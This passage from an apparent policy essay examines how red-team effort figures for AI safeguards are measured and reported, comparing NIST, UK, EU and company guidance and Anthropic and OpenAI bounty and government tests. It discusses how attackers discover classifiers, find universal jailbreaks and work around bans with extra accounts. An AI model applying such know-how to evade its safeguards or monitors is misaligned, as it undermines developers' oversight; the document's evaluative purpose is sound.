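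This objection applies less directly to an uninformed red team, whose members usually suspect that a chatbot has filters. An uninformed test can also validly measure some things, such as how long a newcomer without help would take today. But its result doesn't support a claim about attackers in general, because some of them will know more.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a test affects how to run it. They expect a test of a spam detector, whose attackers can't reach the underlying model, to differ greatly from a test of the worst case for a self-driving car. They are therefore willing to limit an attacker's access when there is a good reason, but much less willing to limit what the attacker knows about the defense.

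### From white-box to black-box, but not back

Carlini and colleagues cover only white-box tests, on the grounds that a defense that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse. An attacker who has the weights and the design can ignore them and just send queries, but an attack that uses them may succeed where every attack by queries alone fails.

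A test shows only the attacks a team found, which may not be all the attacks that exist. Athalye and colleagues noticed that black-box attacks sometimes did better than white-box ones, which should not happen if both teams use their access well. They treat this as a warning sign that the defense has obscured the gradients and the white-box attack has got stuck.

The same can happen when effort is measured in hours. Suppose a team with the weights fails for 100 hours, and a team with ordinary accounts succeeds in 30 (invented figures). The 100 hours can't be a lower bound for attackers who have the weights, because those attackers could also use the other team's attack. Thirty hours is the best available estimate for both kinds of attacker. A white-box test therefore gives a cautious figure for ordinary users only if the testers also try the attacks an ordinary user would try.

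"White-box" access also has to include the design of the defense, because testers with only the model's weights may know less about the filters than a former employee does.

### The clause in the US draft

The most specific advice for deployed AI is in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called NIST AI 800-1 after the US standards agency that published it. This voluntary guidance is a second public draft, and there appears to be no final version. Comments on the draft were due by 15 March 2025, according to the institute's publications page, *Guidelines* (2024).

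The draft recommends that developers give the red team "at least as much information" about the model or system "as would be available to an attacker". They should also "make explicit any respects in which the red team lacks full information" about how the safeguards are designed.

The first half of this clause sets a minimum for what the testers must know, which depends on the attacker the developer chooses. Testers who have read the company's blog meet it if the attacker is a novice who knows only what the company has published, but not if the attacker might have bought documents from a contractor. A developer can therefore run an uninformed test and still satisfy the first half by choosing an ignorant attacker. Under the second half, the developer must still state what the testers didn't know about the design, whichever attacker it chooses.

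However, the draft's list of what a developer should document about each red-team exercise omits what the testers knew about the safeguards. The list covers the team's goal, composition and expertise, along with its "resources, level of access, and time available". A developer who used it as a form could leave out the testers' knowledge without noticing. The draft also doesn't specify who should be told about the gaps. The documentation can be for internal records or for sharing with outsiders, so a developer could record that the testers were uninformed and then publish only their hours.

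Another recommendation is to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker, and to make up for any shortfall by giving the team more resources or an easier task. This is sensible when testers have too little time or computing power, but it is hard to apply when they don't know the defense. In the earlier example, uninformed testers needed 80 hours and informed ones 20, so giving the uninformed team four times as long as the attacker would compensate exactly. But the developer would need an informed test to learn that ratio, so it is simpler to show the testers the design.

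The draft does allow for attackers who learn more later. It says developers should consider what information about bypassing the safeguards may become public, whether they will hear of it first, and how quickly they could fix the problem. They should also consider leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk they expect in practice. The glossary suggests this margin could cover the extra "time, resources, and knowledge" that attackers may have compared with the red team. This is a reasonable fallback when a developer can't run an informed test, but the draft gives no method for deciding how large the margin should be.

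In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a US non-profit, wanted developers to teach red teams the common methods of bypassing safeguards and to have them test models in realistic settings. Both would improve most tests, but teaching common methods doesn't make a test informed. A tester can know every published attack without knowing that a second classifier reads the assistant's answers. The training shortens B, the time spent building an attack, but may do little to shorten D, the time spent working out the defense.

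NIST also maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. It builds on an older series, NIST AI 100-2, and is open for comments until 18 December 2026. In the 2025 edition of the older series, the white-box category covers attackers who know the whole system, including adaptive attackers who know its defenses. The new draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Evaluators can use it to describe what their testers knew, but they aren't required to.

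### The UK principles and safety case

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) starts from the claim a developer wants to make. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises a five-step process in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is enough. The institute also provides a template of questions for the process.

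The part most relevant to attacker knowledge is in the first step, where the institute considers it valuable for developers to include "the threat actors being considered and any assumptions being made". An assumption that attackers don't know how the filters work belongs there, but a developer who has never thought of secrecy as an assumption might not state it.

In the second step, the institute accepts that some details of the safeguards are commercially sensitive, and that "not all details would need to be shared with all parties involved". This is reasonable for a customer or a journalist, but it causes a problem if one of those parties is the red team. In the third step, the institute considers it important that third parties gather or assess the evidence, and suggests bug-bounty platforms and red-teaming organisations for gathering it. A company could follow both pieces of advice by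 hiring an outside red team and telling it nothing about the filters. The test would be independent, but the hours recorded would include the time the team spent discovering how the filters work.

The institute also sees value in publishing the final justification, with parts removed if necessary. Developers have little reason to remove a description of what the testers knew. A developer could keep the whole design secret and still publish the sentence "testers received a description of every safeguard layer and could ask the engineers questions," because it doesn't reveal how the layers work.

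The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which the institute helped to write, has no explicit rule on telling testers about the safeguards. But it requires that testers have at least a novice's affordances and that the test give a lower bound on the safeguards' effectiveness. A developer who expects some novices to learn about the filters therefore has good reason to tell the testers about them too.

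### The EU code and company frameworks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to giving their evaluation teams adequate access, time and information, including the system prompt, training data and earlier test results, as far as these are appropriate to the risk and the method. The commitment to disclosure is broad, but it covers model evaluations in general. A company could meet much of it without explaining how a separate filter works, if it judged the explanation unnecessary.

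Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable. For models above a certain level of risk, the May 2025 version called for red teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has a similar purpose, listed red teaming that relates success to the resources spent as possible evidence that a safeguard is robust. This is in effect a request for an effort claim. Neither clause covered what the red team should know about the safeguards. Both companies revise these documents, so the relevant version for a published figure is the one in force when the company tested the model.

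### What "realistic" leaves open

Several of these documents call for realism. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) also argue that red-teaming research should give more priority to realistic threat models. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their criticism is fair for tests in which the attacker can do things that no user of the product could.

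A realistic attacker can also be well informed. On the day of release, someone with an ordinary account may know only that the company uses classifiers, but a year later they may have a leaked design document. If the developer intends to rely on an effort figure for that year, the informed attacker is realistic too.

A developer can satisfy both requirements by testing in the real product, with its real limits, and telling the testers how the safeguards work. If resources allow, it can add a second team that isn't told and publish both teams' figures.

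### The clauses side by side

| Document | Wording on knowledge, access or realism | Should testers learn how the safeguards work? | Must an effort figure state what they knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | Attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries | Yes, as a minimum | Only through the stated threat model |
| Carlini and colleagues (2019) | "complete knowledge of the inner workings of the defense" | Yes | Yes, through the stated threat model |
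| U.S. AI Safety Institute, AI 800-1 (draft, 2025) | "as would be available to an attacker" | Recommended, up to the attacker's level | Recommends making any gap explicit, but leaves it off the documentation list |
| Hamin, NIST taxonomy (draft, 2026) | Classifies attacks partly by attacker knowledge | Supplies vocabulary, not test rules | No |
| UK AISI, summary of principles (2025) | "any assumptions being made" | No clause; some parties need not get sensitive details | Encouraged, if the developer counts secrecy as an assumption |
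| Example safety case (2025) | Testers' affordances at least equal a novice's | Yes, if affordances include information | Indirectly, because the test must give a lower bound |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Adequate access, time and information for evaluators | Partly, where appropriate | No specific rule |
| Anthropic policy (May 2025) | Realistic access and resources | Omitted | Omitted |
| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | Success in relation to resources | Omitted | Omitted |

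Even a developer who follows every document that applies to it can therefore publish a number of hours without saying what the testers knew. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes the wider problem in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, and recommends that companies standardise how they report robustness. A standard form with a line for the testers' knowledge would fix much of the problem with almost no extra effort.

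### Does a slower attack mean a safer system?

Athalye and colleagues say a defense is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, wants evaluators to estimate "how much misuse safeguards slow down bad actors", and its uplift model converts that delay into a reduction in risk.

Part of the disagreement comes from how they define success. Carlini and colleagues give two common measures of robustness for image classifiers. One of them is

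E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε.

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and x′ is a changed version of x. D measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer f(x′) gets worse, and E is the average over many images. The formula gives the network's average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. The other measure is the average size of the smallest change that fools the network.

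By these definitions, Athalye and colleagues are right, because neither formula includes the time the attacker takes. If a defense makes the same x′ ten times slower to find, neither measure changes.

The harm from misuse depends on how many attackers succeed. Let G(t) be the share of would-be attackers prepared to spend at least t hours. If an attack takes t hours and everyone prepared to work that long succeeds, G(t) is also the share who succeed. Suppose G(t) = e^(−t/40), which means attackers are prepared to work for 40 hours on average. The curve is invented, but it shows when a tenfold delay matters.

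| Attack time before | Attack time after | Share who get through before | Share who get through after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 99.999% | 99.993% |
| 10 hours | 100 hours | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | Almost none | Almost none |

Increasing the delay from one second to ten deters almost nobody, so Athalye and colleagues are right here too. Increasing it from 10 hours to 100 stops nine out of ten of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, and the institute is right to count that. Increasing it beyond 1,000 hours adds almost nothing, because nearly everyone has already given up. For more patient attackers, such as a state's intelligence service, the useful delays would be much longer.

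The two sides also measure different work. The seconds in the 2018 example are the computer time needed to run an attack that somebody has already designed. Red-team hours mostly measure the time people spend looking for an attack. Every attacker has to wait through a slow attack each time he runs it, but a slow search only has to be done once, provided that the first attacker shares what he found and the developer doesn't patch it.

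The cost of the computing power an attack needs also falls over time. If it halved every year (an assumed rate), a tenfold increase would be cancelled out after log₂ 10, or about 3.3 years. This matters most for models with published weights, because the developer can't recall or patch the copies. A company that runs its model as a service can use the delay to notice an attacker and ban the account, so the same number of hours is more useful there if somebody is monitoring the service.

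For some purposes, the attacker's effort doesn't matter. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers also use attacks to find out how badly a system could fail by accident. They give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate attacker might find it. If the system is a self-driving car, it makes little difference whether the attacker needed a minute or a month, because the car may meet the same conditions by chance.

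The institute's view is the better one for an AI service whose main risk is deliberate misuse by people with limited time. But those who hold it need a clause on attacker knowledge more than the researchers who reject it, who ask only whether a successful attack exists and so can assume that the attacker knows everything. Anyone who counts the hours an attack takes has to say who spent them and what they knew about the defense, because a leak of its design can multiply the number of people who get past it.

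## What developers' published effort figures assumed

Some of the best-documented effort figures come from Anthropic, which has tested several versions of one safeguard and published papers, contest results and bounty rules about it. Even these documents omit some of what the testers knew about the safeguard.

### The 4,720 hours

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier that can stop an answer partway through. They trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Participants got ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one jailbreak that would get answers to them all. Anthropic offered up to $15,000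 per report, depending on how many questions it covered.

No report covered all ten, even when answers needed only half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The abstract's figure of more than 3,000 hours of effort is cautious, since the researchers' best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The researchers estimated participants' working hours from when they sent queries, without timing them directly. They divided the programme into short blocks of equal length and counted a participant as working throughout any block in which he or she sent at least one query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The researchers acknowledge that those participants may have overstated their hours, in which case the estimated total is also too high.

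It is also hard to tell from the total how long any one person worked. The researchers estimate that 183 participants were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. If those people did nearly all the work, they averaged about 26 hours each, or between 18 and 41 hours across the interval. But a few could have worked for 200 hours while many gave up after two. Applying the earlier calculation for 30 unsuccessful testers to these 183 gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort.

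The paper's only sentence on the testers' knowledge states that Anthropic described the system's architecture to them. Participants therefore knew there were two filters and, unlike the hypothetical team in the 200-hour example, didn't have to discover the second one. In the D + B model, this spared them part of D, the time spent working out the defense.

How much of D was left depends on the description, which Anthropic hasn't published. It may have been a diagram with two boxes, or included the constitution, the training method and the thresholds. According to a footnote, the researchers left certain details out of the paper "to preserve system security", but it doesn't specify whether the participants had received them, so the participants may have known more than the paper's readers do. However, the paper came out after the test and includes the constitution for chemical weapons and the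 instructions that frame the classifiers' task. Someone who read it in February 2025 could therefore have started with a better understanding of the design than the participants had.

For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed the half-detail threshold, and try once more. The researchers call this arrangement conservative, which is true for novices but not for attackers who can judge the answers themselves.

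Three other features of the test affect how to interpret the hours. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, so the hours describe attacks on a system that refused far too much to be sold as a product. Anthropic paid out $95,000, almost $3,000 of it for answering the survey, and the rest comes to about $19 per estimated hour. Participants could earn the reward with a report at half detail, so they had little reason to go further. The researchers say stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

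Third, some of the effort went into satisfying the grader. The researchers ran a random tenth of the participants' queries on a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% of the answers passed. They think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. Many of the highest-scoring answers were also less useful than their scores implied. By the stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

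One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a flaw in the surrounding software then let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). They didn't count this against the classifiers. That is fair in a claim about classifiers, but a claim about the whole system should count it, since an attacker gets the text either way.

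### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. According to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

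The prototype withstood 4,720 hours of red-teaming. Anthropic then published a paper about the design, and red-teamers broke the next version after 3,700 hours. Too much else had changed between the two tests to treat these results as evidence for Kerckhoffs's principle.

| | Bounty | Demo |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of traffic | Apparently the updated version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals |
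| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| People | 405 invited from about 800 applicants | Anyone; 13,960 people tried it |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Design information | A description of the architecture | The published paper, for those who read it |
| Feedback | Pass or fail for each answer, with one retry | An automatic grader during the attack |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report | None at first, then $10,000 and $20,000 from the third day |

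The difference in refusals could explain the result by itself. A filter that blocks nearly half of all harmless traffic is much harder to get past than one that blocks almost none of it. The larger crowd and the instant grader would also have helped the attackers. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real service it could have updated the classifiers and investigated suspicious users. There is no record of how many participants had read the paper, so nobody can estimate how much it helped them.

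The 3,700 hours are the combined time of everybody in the group, including those who failed, so they also don't show how long the jailbreak took. Anthropic didn't publish the hours of the team that found it. The total depends on who is counted. Anthropic included only people who had passed at least one question, to focus on those with some skill, which leaves out anyone who never passed one, however long they worked. Counting everybody who tried the demo gives more than 10,000 hours and 800,000 chats for the same jailbreak.

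A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a bug bounty on the first version had found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 accounts attribute that jailbreak to the public demo and report none from the bounty. The later paper is probably referring to the demo, but someone who read only that paper could easily associate the jailbreak with the wrong system and the wrong number of hours.

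### The 2026 successor

In January 2026, Anthropic published results for four later systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first was its own implementation of the old design, with separate input and output filters. The second used one "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question. The third screened exchanges with a classifier that takes less compute, and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The fourth, the production version, used a probe for the first check. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

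The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the protected model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
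| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 33 hours on average |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 30 hours |

Anthropic also estimates the total effort against the production version at 1,736 hours, and the paper's abstract pairs this figure with the fact that no attack answered all eight questions. The 30 hours reported by the successful participant are a better first guide to what a single attacker faces. Readers given only the total would not expect one person to have got most of the answers in less than a week's full-time work.

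The thousands of hours that participants in the earlier bounty spent without finding a universal jailbreak are compatible with one person finding one in a few days. Active participants in that bounty averaged about 26 hours each, and the four universal jailbreaks of the old design took an average of 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the two systems had very different refusal rates.

The table also makes the evidence that the production version is the strongest look better than it is, because the last row rests on one discovery. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage version's rate, they would produce one or none about 48% of the time. Both percentages rely on the simplifying assumption that every query is an independent try with the same chance of success. The test is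 therefore fairly good evidence of an improvement on the old design, but almost no evidence of an improvement on the two-stage version.

The researchers also note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. That system had only one discovery, so its minimum is that discovery's time. The two-stage version had five, and the fastest of five will usually be faster than a single one even when the systems are equally strong. These times leave out the people who found nothing.

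The 1,736 hours also can't be compared directly with the 4,720. Both totals count blocks of time that contained a query, but the 1,736 uses five-minute blocks, while the block length for the 4,720 was fitted to a survey. Five-minute blocks would credit someone who sends a query every 20 minutes with 15 minutes of work per hour, while twenty-minute blocks would credit them with the full hour. The 1,736 hours also work out to about 114 attempts per hour, or one every 32 seconds. That rate suggests that scripts sent many of the attempts, so the total may mix human and machine hours.

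### What the bounty participants were told

The 2026 paper describes most of the test conditions. Participants had the eight target questions and attacked the defended model through an API, a connection that lets programs send queries. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. For the two-stage and production versions, Anthropic also gave participants practice questions with the grader's rubrics (checklists), because this led to better reports. Participants could therefore judge their practice answers much as the grader would.

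But the paper doesn't say whether anyone described the new architecture to participants. It is reasonable to guess that the researchers did, since they write that the protocol largely followed the 2025 one, which included such a description. If they didn't, participants could still have read the 2025 paper, but parts of it would have misled them, because it describes separate filters for questions and answers, while the production version checks both together and also uses the model's internal activity.

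The bounty rules also leave unclear whether Anthropic tells participants how the defense works. When Anthropic (2025) announced a bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in May 2025, it promised selected participants "detailed instructions and feedback". The Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the rules as of March 2026. Participants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to the latest model with its live classifiers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers "details about the classifiers and safety mitigations". Anthropic may share such details with participants, or the clause may be there to stop them from publishing what they work out for themselves.

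The paper's most interesting result on attacker knowledge is in a footnote. In the bounty on the two-stage version, no single jailbreak got the system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

This is close to a comparison of two groups on one safeguard, but it is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't identify the experts or say how many hours they needed, what they knew about the design or what feedback they got. If they had the full design documents, their success might show how much the lack of those documents hindered the bounty participants. If they knew no more than the participants, their success shows the value of skill and automation. Either way, the bounty alone would have made the two-stage version look stronger than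 it was, and the production version's 1,736 hours come from the same kind of bounty.

### What government testers received

The clearest published descriptions of informed tests come from work with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described what they had given these government testers, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and safeguard details from both companies.

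Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI and AISI testers received details of the safeguards' architecture, known vulnerabilities, internal safeguards reports, and specific prohibited requests with the criteria for judging them. The testers could attack prototypes before release and practise on unprotected and partly protected versions. They saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, and at critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of patching a single weakness.

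Anthropic says the documents helped the testers choose promising targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". It thus acknowledges that D is a real part of the effort and that a briefing reduces it. But Anthropic didn't publish how many hours the testers spent, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

OpenAI gave the UK institute similar help with its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers got models without some of their guardrails, prototypes, internal policy guidance and details of the safeguards' design. They could also read the reasoning of the monitoring model that decides whether a conversation is harmful. OpenAI turned off account bans and switched off individual layers so that the testers could examine the others separately. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports,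 including a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitors.

OpenAI adds that real attackers would not have these advantages, and that some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. This is convincing for the bans and the monitor's reasoning, which OpenAI controls, but less so for the design, which can leak. Readers who discount the government results because the testers had unrealistic help should do so for the access and feedback, but be much more careful about doing so for knowledge of the design.

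OpenAI also reports that, towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system set off many moderation flags. It concludes that a real attacker would probably lose the account before finishing. For a service that bans users, the number of flags may be a better measure of effort than hours. OpenAI didn't publish how many flags the attack set off or how many lead to a ban, but with invented figures of 300 flags and a ban after five, an attacker would need 60 accounts, however quickly he worked. Bans would be weaker protection against a second attacker who copies the finished jailbreak, since he may set off few flags or none.

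CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, helped its team understand the architecture before they red-teamed the released product. An effort figure that counted only the later red-teaming would have left out this learning time. The team found two security flaws but at first considered them useless because of the product's other protections. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team with less time might have stopped at its first judgement and reported no usable attack.

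### Hours, attempts and refusal rates

OpenAI's September 2025 account also mentions more than 5,000 hours of internal and external testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns. It refers readers to the system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Readers can't tell from the total alone what the testers knew, how many there were, or whether they succeeded. The total also combines campaigns in which testers may have attacked different versions with different briefings.

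Some newer documents measure robustness by something other than attacker effort. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A refusal rate doesn't show how long anyone worked to find the prompts, and it depends on which models the prompts were written to beat. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models generated the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so lower scores for those models are expected. If the 91.5% comes from a similar set, part of the gap reflects the choice of prompts.

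The card also describes a test that is closer to an effort claim. Automated attackers talk with the model and adjust to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Unlike a plain refusal rate, this makes the budget explicit. However, OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in production. The attackers had no classifiers to discover, so the result can't show how much effort discovering them would take. It may still be a useful estimate of the protection that remains if an attacker gets past every classifier.

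According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had provided. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The report also cites the 40-fold increase that Davies described and calls it a difference in "expert effort", although the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew.

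### The tests compared

The table below covers the tests with the most published detail. "Queries" means testers could send messages to the defended system and see its answers.

| Test | Effort | Result | Knowledge | Access | Feedback | Still unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | About 4,720 hours; 183 active people | No universal jailbreak of the classifiers | Description of the architecture | Queries | Pass or fail, one retry | Content of the description; hours per person |
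| Public demo | About 3,700 hours, or over 10,000 for all users | One universal jailbreak | Published paper available | Queries | Automatic grader | The finder's hours; who read the paper |
| Two-stage version, bounty | 569,000 queries | Five high-risk vulnerabilities | Practice questions and rubrics | Queries | Rubrics for practice answers | Whether anyone described the architecture |
| Two-stage version, outside experts | "Substantial" | Universal jailbreaks | Unstated | Unstated, with automated tools | Unstated | Hours, team and briefing |
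| Production version, bounty | About 1,736 hours; 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, found in 30 hours | Practice questions and rubrics | Queries | Rubrics for practice answers | Whether anyone described the architecture |
| Government tests of Anthropic's classifiers | Unstated | Several universal jailbreaks | Architecture, known weaknesses, content rules | Prototypes and unprotected models | Live classifier scores | Hours |
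| UK institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards | Unstated | Over a dozen vulnerability reports | Safeguard design and internal policy | Prototypes, separate layers, no bans | The monitor's reasoning | Hours and number of flags |

The government testers knew by far the most about the defenses, but neither company published how many hours those testers worked. The bounties have published hours or query counts, but only the first has an account of what participants knew about the design, and it is one line long. Readers therefore can't calculate from these documents how many hours a briefing saves. The government testers' greater success can't be credited to knowledge alone, because they were also specialists with better access, better feedback and months of contact with the developers.

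### One figure as a complete claim

"Over 3,000 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak" is accurate but omits most of the test conditions. A complete version, based on the 2025 paper, might read as follows.

Over two months, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each, attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The longest time any person or team spent is unknown. Participants had ten target questions and a description of the architecture, but it is unknown whether the description covered the constitution, training data, thresholds or earlier weaknesses. They could send queries and see the answers, but had no reported access to the weights. It is also unknown whether they could see classifier scores, whether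 a block notice named the classifier responsible, and whether repeated blocks led to a ban. For most of the programme, they learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once, but what feedback they got in the rest of it is unknown. No report answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, apart from one apparent success that Anthropic traced to a software flaw. The result applies to people with similar skill, time and information, and has not been tested against people who know the full design.

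Anthropic could probably fill most of these gaps from its own records. Its logs record when each participant sent queries, and someone there must have written or given the description of the architecture. Anthropic could publish the longest individual effort and a list of the briefing's topics in a few lines, without revealing to attackers how the classifiers work.

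## The case for keeping safeguards secret

A developer could publish what its testers knew without revealing how its classifiers work. Publishing the design itself goes further, and there are good reasons not to do it. Even critics of secrecy accept some of them. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw lessons for AI from the long dispute over openness in computer security. They call the idea that hiding a system's workings can protect it "in a technical sense correct", but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which they consider risky at best and a source of false confidence at worst.

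### Attackers without inside knowledge

Few people who misuse a chatbot have read its design documents, so testers who have read them may make the safeguards look weaker than they are in practice. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) use a similar argument to exclude from their study attacks that need a model's weights. They consider these attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their weights closely.

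A safeguard's design is harder to guard than a model's weights. A thief has to copy very large files to steal a big model's weights, while an engineer can explain how the filters work in one conversation.

People with permission to hold sensitive material have leaked it before. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes two cases. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In the other case, a company working for Anthropic left a folder open to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning a model, although there is no evidence that anyone misused it. Neither leak revealed how a safeguard worked, but a safeguard's design could leak in the same ways. One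 attacker who knew the design could then share a finished jailbreak with people who don't know it.

### Detection and bans

Discovering how a filter works is risky as well as slow. An attacker who doesn't know what triggers it has to learn by setting it off repeatedly, and every block gives the developer another chance to notice him. In the earlier example, an attack set off 300 moderation flags and the developer banned an account after five, so the attacker needed 60 accounts. If 200 of those flags came from working out the defense, an informed attacker would set off only 100 and need 20 accounts. For a novice who has to get past an identity check for each account, the 40 extra accounts could be a bigger obstacle than the extra hours.

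But most of the protection from bans doesn't have to be secret. The company could announce its five-flag rule and publish the design, and the attacker would still need 20 accounts. Only the other 40 accounts depend on secrecy, and the company can lose that extra protection without a leak, because an attacker may learn a good deal from harmless questions, or from practising on a copy of the filter, without setting off any flags on the real service. A developer that relies on bans should therefore count the flags testers set off as well as the hours they spend, including for testers who know the design.

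### Fast repairs and the reports they depend on

A company that runs its own model can change a safeguard for every user at once. AI Frontiers, which is otherwise critical of developers, agrees that they can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. If a design leaks, the developer can add a layer or retrain a classifier, so the old design may need to stay secret for only a few months.

A fast fix helps only once the developer knows about the problem. If a fix takes one day but nobody reports the jailbreak for 90 days, attackers have 91 days to use it. Many companies make reporting difficult. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. In October 2025, one of the researchers behind the AI Frontiers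 article emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak and got only an automated reply.

*From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 joint post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), tries to adapt the reporting methods used for ordinary software to AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the two bodies suggest principles for safeguard bypass bounty programmes and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes. The principles draw on the NCSC's toolkit for software vulnerabilities and AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest. The two bodies hope such programmes will help keep safeguards fit for purpose after release, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports, but they also warn that a company without the right groundwork may mishandle the reports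 it receives. How open the programmes should be is still unsettled. Parsons (2026) takes up this question in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, written for Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties.

These programmes strengthen the argument from fast repairs for jailbreaks. They strengthen it less for leaked designs, because someone who has bought a company's internal documents has no reason to report the leak and keeps a head start even after the company retrains its classifiers.

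### Who gains from publication

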